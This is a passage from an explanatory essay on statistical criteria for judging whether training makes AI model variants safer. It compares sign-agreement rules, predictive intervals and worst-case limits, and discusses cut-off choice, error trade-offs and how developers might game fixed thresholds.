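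| Worst-case limit of no increase | Variant 10 rose by 4 points | Fails |

An evaluator who tested only one variant would find a clear improvement with eight of the ten variants, no clear change with variant 9, and a clear deterioration with variant 10.

For the two-stage rule, σ is 0.7 points, so γ is 1.63. Nine changes are larger than γ in magnitude and nine are negative, but only eight variants clearly improved, because variant 9 improved by less than γ and variant 10 worsened by more than γ. The rule would still give the verdict "robust" if variant 9 had also risen by 4 points, because eight of ten is exactly 80%.

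The predictive interval comes from this formula:

mean ± t × √(τ² + s² / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the ten changes, and τ is the true spread between variants, which was 2.7 points after subtracting measurement noise. For ten variants, t is 2.26. The term s²/n reflects uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as the evaluator tests more variants, but τ² doesn't shrink. Even with a thousand variants, the interval would extend about 5.3 points on either side of the mean if the spread stayed the same.

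The same calculation gives a 17% chance that a new variant would get worse, but it assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. That is doubtful when nine results lie fairly close together and one lies far away. The training may improve most models and make a particular kind worse. A bell curve would then describe neither group well, and the evaluator would learn more by finding out what variant 10 has in common with other models that got worse.

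A worst-case limit needs a rule for measurement error. A strict rule requires the evaluator to show that each variant is safe, so a variant passes only if the upper end of its interval lies below the limit. A lenient rule fails a variant only if the lower end lies above the limit. With one-sided 95% intervals and a limit of zero, variant 9 fails the strict rule but passes the lenient one, while variant 10 fails both.

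The strict version can reject good models if the test is small. If the training had reduced every variant's true rate by 3 points, at least one of the ten would still fail about 58% of the time. With four times as many answers per variant, all ten would almost always pass.

### Why both verdicts can be right

The two-stage rule and the worst-case limit lead to opposite conclusions from the same ten numbers because they suit different claims. The two-stage rule suits the claim "this training usually makes models of this kind safer", which can be true even though variant 10 is an exception. That one exception is enough to disprove "every variant that we released is now safer", so the worst-case limit suits that claim better.

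So a research team choosing a training method could reasonably rely on the two-stage verdict, as long as the variants aren't too closely related. A company about to release all ten variants couldn't rely on it, but could release the eight that clearly improved, test variant 9 further and hold back variant 10.

Some published "worst-case" figures are averages. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, score 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They give each item in several reworded forms and in a simulated deployment scenario. Users of the dashboard can average all the scores, or take each item's lowest score and average those. Switching to the lowest scores cuts the models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points and can change their ranking. But a model could still do well on this average while failing disastrously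 on a few items, so it can't replace a limit that every item or variant must meet.

Chance probably causes part of the drop. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each of five versions of an item safely, and its answers were independent, its average score would be 95%, but it would answer all five safely only 77% of the time. That is a drop of 18 points, even though no version was more likely than another to produce an unsafe answer.

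### Level, comparison and absence claims

The strict worst-case limit is the natural choice for a level claim about several released models. The upper end of each variant's confidence interval, not just its measured rate, should be below the limit. Suppose the limit is 2%. If a variant gives 15 harmful answers in 1,000, its measured rate is 1.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval extends to 2.5%, so the result doesn't establish a rate below the limit. With 75 harmful answers in 5,000, the measured rate is the same, but the interval extends only to 1.9%. If the claim is about the average user instead, the evaluator needs a mean weighted by how many people use each variant.

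Comparison claims need different criteria depending on how far they reach:

| Comparison claim | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| This new model is safer than that old one | An interval for the difference between those two models |
| This recipe makes one base model safer, whatever the training seed | Mean and standard deviation over training seeds, with each seed's result |
| This method usually makes models safer | Two-stage rule |
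| This method will make the next model safer | Predictive interval |
| This method made every released model safer | Worst-case limit |

A sign vote ignores the size of each change, so it is most useful when the sizes aren't comparable. If five teams tested the same intervention with different judges and different definitions of harm, the average of their results would have no clear meaning, but it would still be informative to count how many teams found an improvement.

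None of the agreement criteria suits an absence claim, because clean runs always agree. If ten variants each have 300 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for each variant. Pooling the 3,000 runs gives a limit of 0.1%, but only for the average over the ten variants. One of them could still have a rate close to 1%. An evaluator should therefore report the limit for each variant.

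### Who sets the cut-offs, and when?

The verdict on the ten variants depends on cut-offs that someone has to choose. If an evaluator replaced γ with the smallest change that matters in practice and set that at 3 points, eight of the ten changes would be large enough and the verdict would still be "robust improvement". At 4 points, only six would be large enough, which is below the 66% cut-off, so the verdict would become "no robust signal". Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could justify either verdict.

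That is the main reason to fix the cut-offs beforehand. The argument for waiting is that evaluators need to know something about the data to choose sensible cut-offs. The IPCC could judge 90% sign agreement too strict for rainfall only because it knew how rainfall projections behave. An evaluator with a new kind of test may not know how noisy it is. Evaluators can resolve much of this conflict by using a pilot to set the cut-offs and then running the main test on new data.

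Cut-offs are partly arbitrary even when chosen in advance. Larsen calls the 0.8 threshold for stability "somewhat arbitrary" and reports results for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. For Llama 3.1, the share of unstable requests rises from 6.2% to 17.6% over that range, so a claim such as "about a tenth of requests are unstable" depends on the threshold. Gemma 3 has the lowest share at every threshold, but the two Qwen models swap ranks between 0.75 and 0.80, so Larsen's data don't show which of them is more stable.

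It is less clear who should choose the criterion. A developer knows its models best and can estimate the noise from its own tests, but it benefits from a lenient rule. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it sees less data and may be slow to revise a threshold that works poorly. The IPCC used common thresholds across its physical science volume and allowed justified exceptions in individual chapters. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be for an outside body to set a default that developers could change only if they published their reason before the test.

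Expert judgement can also be used alongside a cut-off. IPCC authors weigh the evidence and agreement behind a finding, then state their confidence in it or its likelihood. Experts can account for a shared flaw that a count of models would miss. But their judgement is harder for outsiders to check, and a developer with a release date has reasons to judge generously.

### False alarms and missed hazards

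A high threshold for agreement is cautious when the claim is that models became safer, because the more serious error is then to announce an improvement that didn't happen. When the claim is that models became more dangerous, the same threshold can keep a real deterioration from being reported. If seven of ten variants clearly got worse and three clearly improved, sign agreement would be 70%, and under AR6's cut-offs the result would count as "conflicting signals" rather than a robust deterioration.

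Climate scientists have had a bitter dispute about these two errors. The usual way to study whether global warming contributed to a flood is to estimate how probable such floods are with and without warming. An alternative, the "storyline" approach, takes the weather pattern that caused the flood as given and estimates how warming changed the flood's severity. *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) describes how the two methods led to different conclusions about a 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. A team using the probability method found no effect of warming and thought it might even have made the event less likely. A team using the storyline method concluded that warming had put more water into the air and made the flood worse.

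Defenders of the probability method argue that the storyline method could overstate the role of climate change, and that a mistaken attribution could lead to poor decisions about what to prepare for. Supporters of the storyline method worry about missed hazards. When models simulate storms badly, the probability method will often find no detectable effect, and people may take that as evidence that there is none. Winsberg, Lloyd and Oreskes argue that both sides make value judgements, because each method reduces either false alarms or missed hazards by making the other more likely. Lloyd and Oreskes had already argued for a similar alternative to the usual method, so they aren't neutral observers.

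*Climate Change Attribution* (Lloyd and Oreskes, 2018) argues that neither approach is right in an absolute sense, and that how much society should worry about overestimating or underestimating harm depends on the context. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of tropical cyclones in which Knutson and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same evidence depending on the standard of proof. When they required 95% certainty, they had low confidence in any human influence on cyclone intensity. Under a standard of "more likely than not", ten of the eleven authors concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense, and eight concluded that human activity had contributed.

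Lloyd and colleagues recommend the lower standard for uses such as civil lawsuits, where US and British courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might need strong evidence before announcing that a model is safer, but only moderate evidence of a hazard before pausing a release to investigate.

The case against a low bar for hazards is that false alarms also do harm. They delay useful models and take time from investigating real problems, and staff who see many of them may start to ignore alarms. A developer may also respond to a false alarm by training the model to refuse more, which makes it less useful for harmless requests.

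If someone can put rough numbers on these costs, they imply a cut-off. Suppose that a variant is either harmless, with no change in its rate, or hazardous, with a rise of δ points, and that a share π of variants is hazardous. If a missed hazard is k times as bad as a false alarm, and measured changes have a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_d, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

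cut-off = δ/2 + (σ_d² / δ) × ln[(1 − π) / (πk)]

The evaluator raises an alarm if the measured change is above the cut-off. With a δ of 3 points, a σ_d of 0.99 points as in the ten-variant example, and one variant in ten hazardous, the results are:

| How many times worse a missed hazard is | Cut-off | Harmless variants that raise an alarm | Hazardous variants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 1% | 21% |
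| 20 | 1.2 points | 11% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 24% | 1% |

People will disagree about k, and nobody knows π exactly. But a conventional 5% significance level also implies a view of these costs, one the reader can't see.

Moving the cut-off lowers one error rate but raises the other, while collecting more answers lowers both. With four times as many answers and a cut-off of 1.2 points, both rates in the example fall below 1%.

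Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's criterion, or how readily they raise an alarm, from their discriminability, or how well they can tell when an alarm is warranted. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this distinction to refusals. Across 13 models, changing the system prompt affected how readily the models refused more than how well they separated unsafe requests from safe ones. This held in three overlapping datasets, though one contained only 28 requests, 8 of them unsafe. A system prompt that raises the refusal rate can therefore look like a safety improvement on a test containing only harmful requests, when much of the change is a greater readiness to refuse any request.

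### Is an outlier noise or the finding?

Extreme results are often flukes, especially in small tests. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), three judge models graded answers with and without an answer key. One judge's agreement with the reference labels fell by 16.7 points without the key, by far the most striking result, but it rested on few cases. A hierarchical model that combined the three judges reduced the estimated drop to 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 25.7. The paper warns against relying on the larger figure.

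Variant 10, by contrast, does seem to have got worse. The same method shrinks its measured rise of 4 points only to about 3.2, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.0, because its measurement error is small compared with the spread between variants.

An evaluator might still want to exclude variant 10, for example because someone had loaded the wrong weights or the judge had misread its style of answer. Either is a good reason if the evaluator can demonstrate it. Exclusion would also change a verdict, because the 95% predictive interval would then run from −7.0 to −0.2 and the training would pass that criterion.

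Retesting with new answers is better than arguing about the old ones, but the rule for retests has to cover good results as well as bad ones. If only bad results are retested, and passing either test is enough, unsafe variants will pass more often. A variant that truly got worse by 1 point has about a 16% chance of showing no increase in one test of this size, and about a 29% chance of showing no increase in at least one of two.

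A robotics experiment shows how an average can hide a result that points the other way. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a robot-control model that misunderstood reworded instructions. They then compared the original and edited models on the same simulated tasks. One of the edits went through a check with five seeds:

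| Seed | Trials | Successes before | Successes after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 512 | 451 | 465 | +2.7 |
| 37 | 512 | 458 | 464 | +1.2 |
| 61 | 65 | 58 | 59 | +1.5 |
| 67 | 63 | 57 | 58 | +1.6 |
| 73 | 381 | 332 | 330 | −0.5 |
| All | 1,533 | 1,356 | 1,376 | +1.3 |

The total suggests a modest, reliable gain, but the edited model did slightly worse with seed 73. Taken alone, that loss is well within chance, since two trials changed from failure to success and four changed the other way (p = 0.69).

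Seed 73's result isn't significantly different from zero, but it looks quite different from the results for the other four seeds. Across those four, 23 trials improved and only one got worse. If every seed had the same balance of gains and losses, and the changed outcomes were independent, four or more of the five losses would fall under seed 73 only about 0.3% of the time. That probability rises to around 1% after correcting for the fact that any of the five seeds could have been the odd one out.

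The seed itself may not be the cause. The seeds had different numbers of trials, so the mix of instructions may explain the difference. Some instructions also appeared under several seeds, so the trials weren't independent. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that every seed confirms the gain. They published the results by seed, so readers can see the problem and look for an explanation, which they couldn't do from the total alone.

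This edit would have passed a sign vote, since four of five seeds (80%) had the same sign, but in two of those four only a single trial changed.

### Do fixed rules encourage easy tests?

A public threshold gives developers a reason to choose variants that will pass it. Suppose three of ten variants clearly got worse and seven clearly improved. Agreement is 70%, so the two-stage rule gives "conflicting signals". If the developer adds five more checkpoints of a model that improved, agreement rises to 80% (twelve of fifteen) and the verdict changes to "robust", even though the extra checkpoints add almost no information about other models.

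Related models can also distort a result without anyone intending it. The IPCC warns that an ensemble is more likely to miss a real change if it includes several related simulations that show no signal.

A worst-case limit instead tempts developers to test less. If one variant in twenty breaks the limit, a developer who tests five randomly chosen variants has a 77% chance of finding none that fail. With twenty variants, the chance falls to 36%. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found a similar effect of added conditions in coding tests of six models. When the prompts either all kept or all masked a familiar identifier, the models agreed, meaning all passed or all failed, in 60–81% of cases. When agreement had to hold across both settings, the figure fell to 20–39%.

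These arguments support regulating the choice of variants, but they don't justify abandoning fixed rules. Without a rule, a developer can choose both the variants and how to interpret the results. With a published rule, critics can at least ask why a particular variant was missing.

One remedy is to use a mechanical rule to decide which test instructions are held out. Zhang and colleagues converted each instruction's identifier into a number with a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random, and assigned the instruction to the practice or held-out set based on whether the number was odd or even. They then tested their edits on all 765 held-out rewordings. They also disclosed that an earlier test on 200 had shown no significant gain.

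The measured gain depended heavily on the mix of rewordings. The best edit raised success from 59.8% to 78.2% on the 174 hardest rewordings, which replaced the names of objects and actions with descriptions, but only from 94.1% to 96.1% on the rest. Someone free to choose the rewordings could therefore have reported a gain of either 18 points or 2.

Adding variants is useful only if they still test the same thing. A person checked a sample of the rewritten items used by Emmerson and colleagues and found that 83% preserved the original harm. Under a worst-case limit, one faulty rewording could make a safe model fail, so the evaluator has to check the variants before the test. Checking only the variants that produced failures would give the developer another way to remove bad results.
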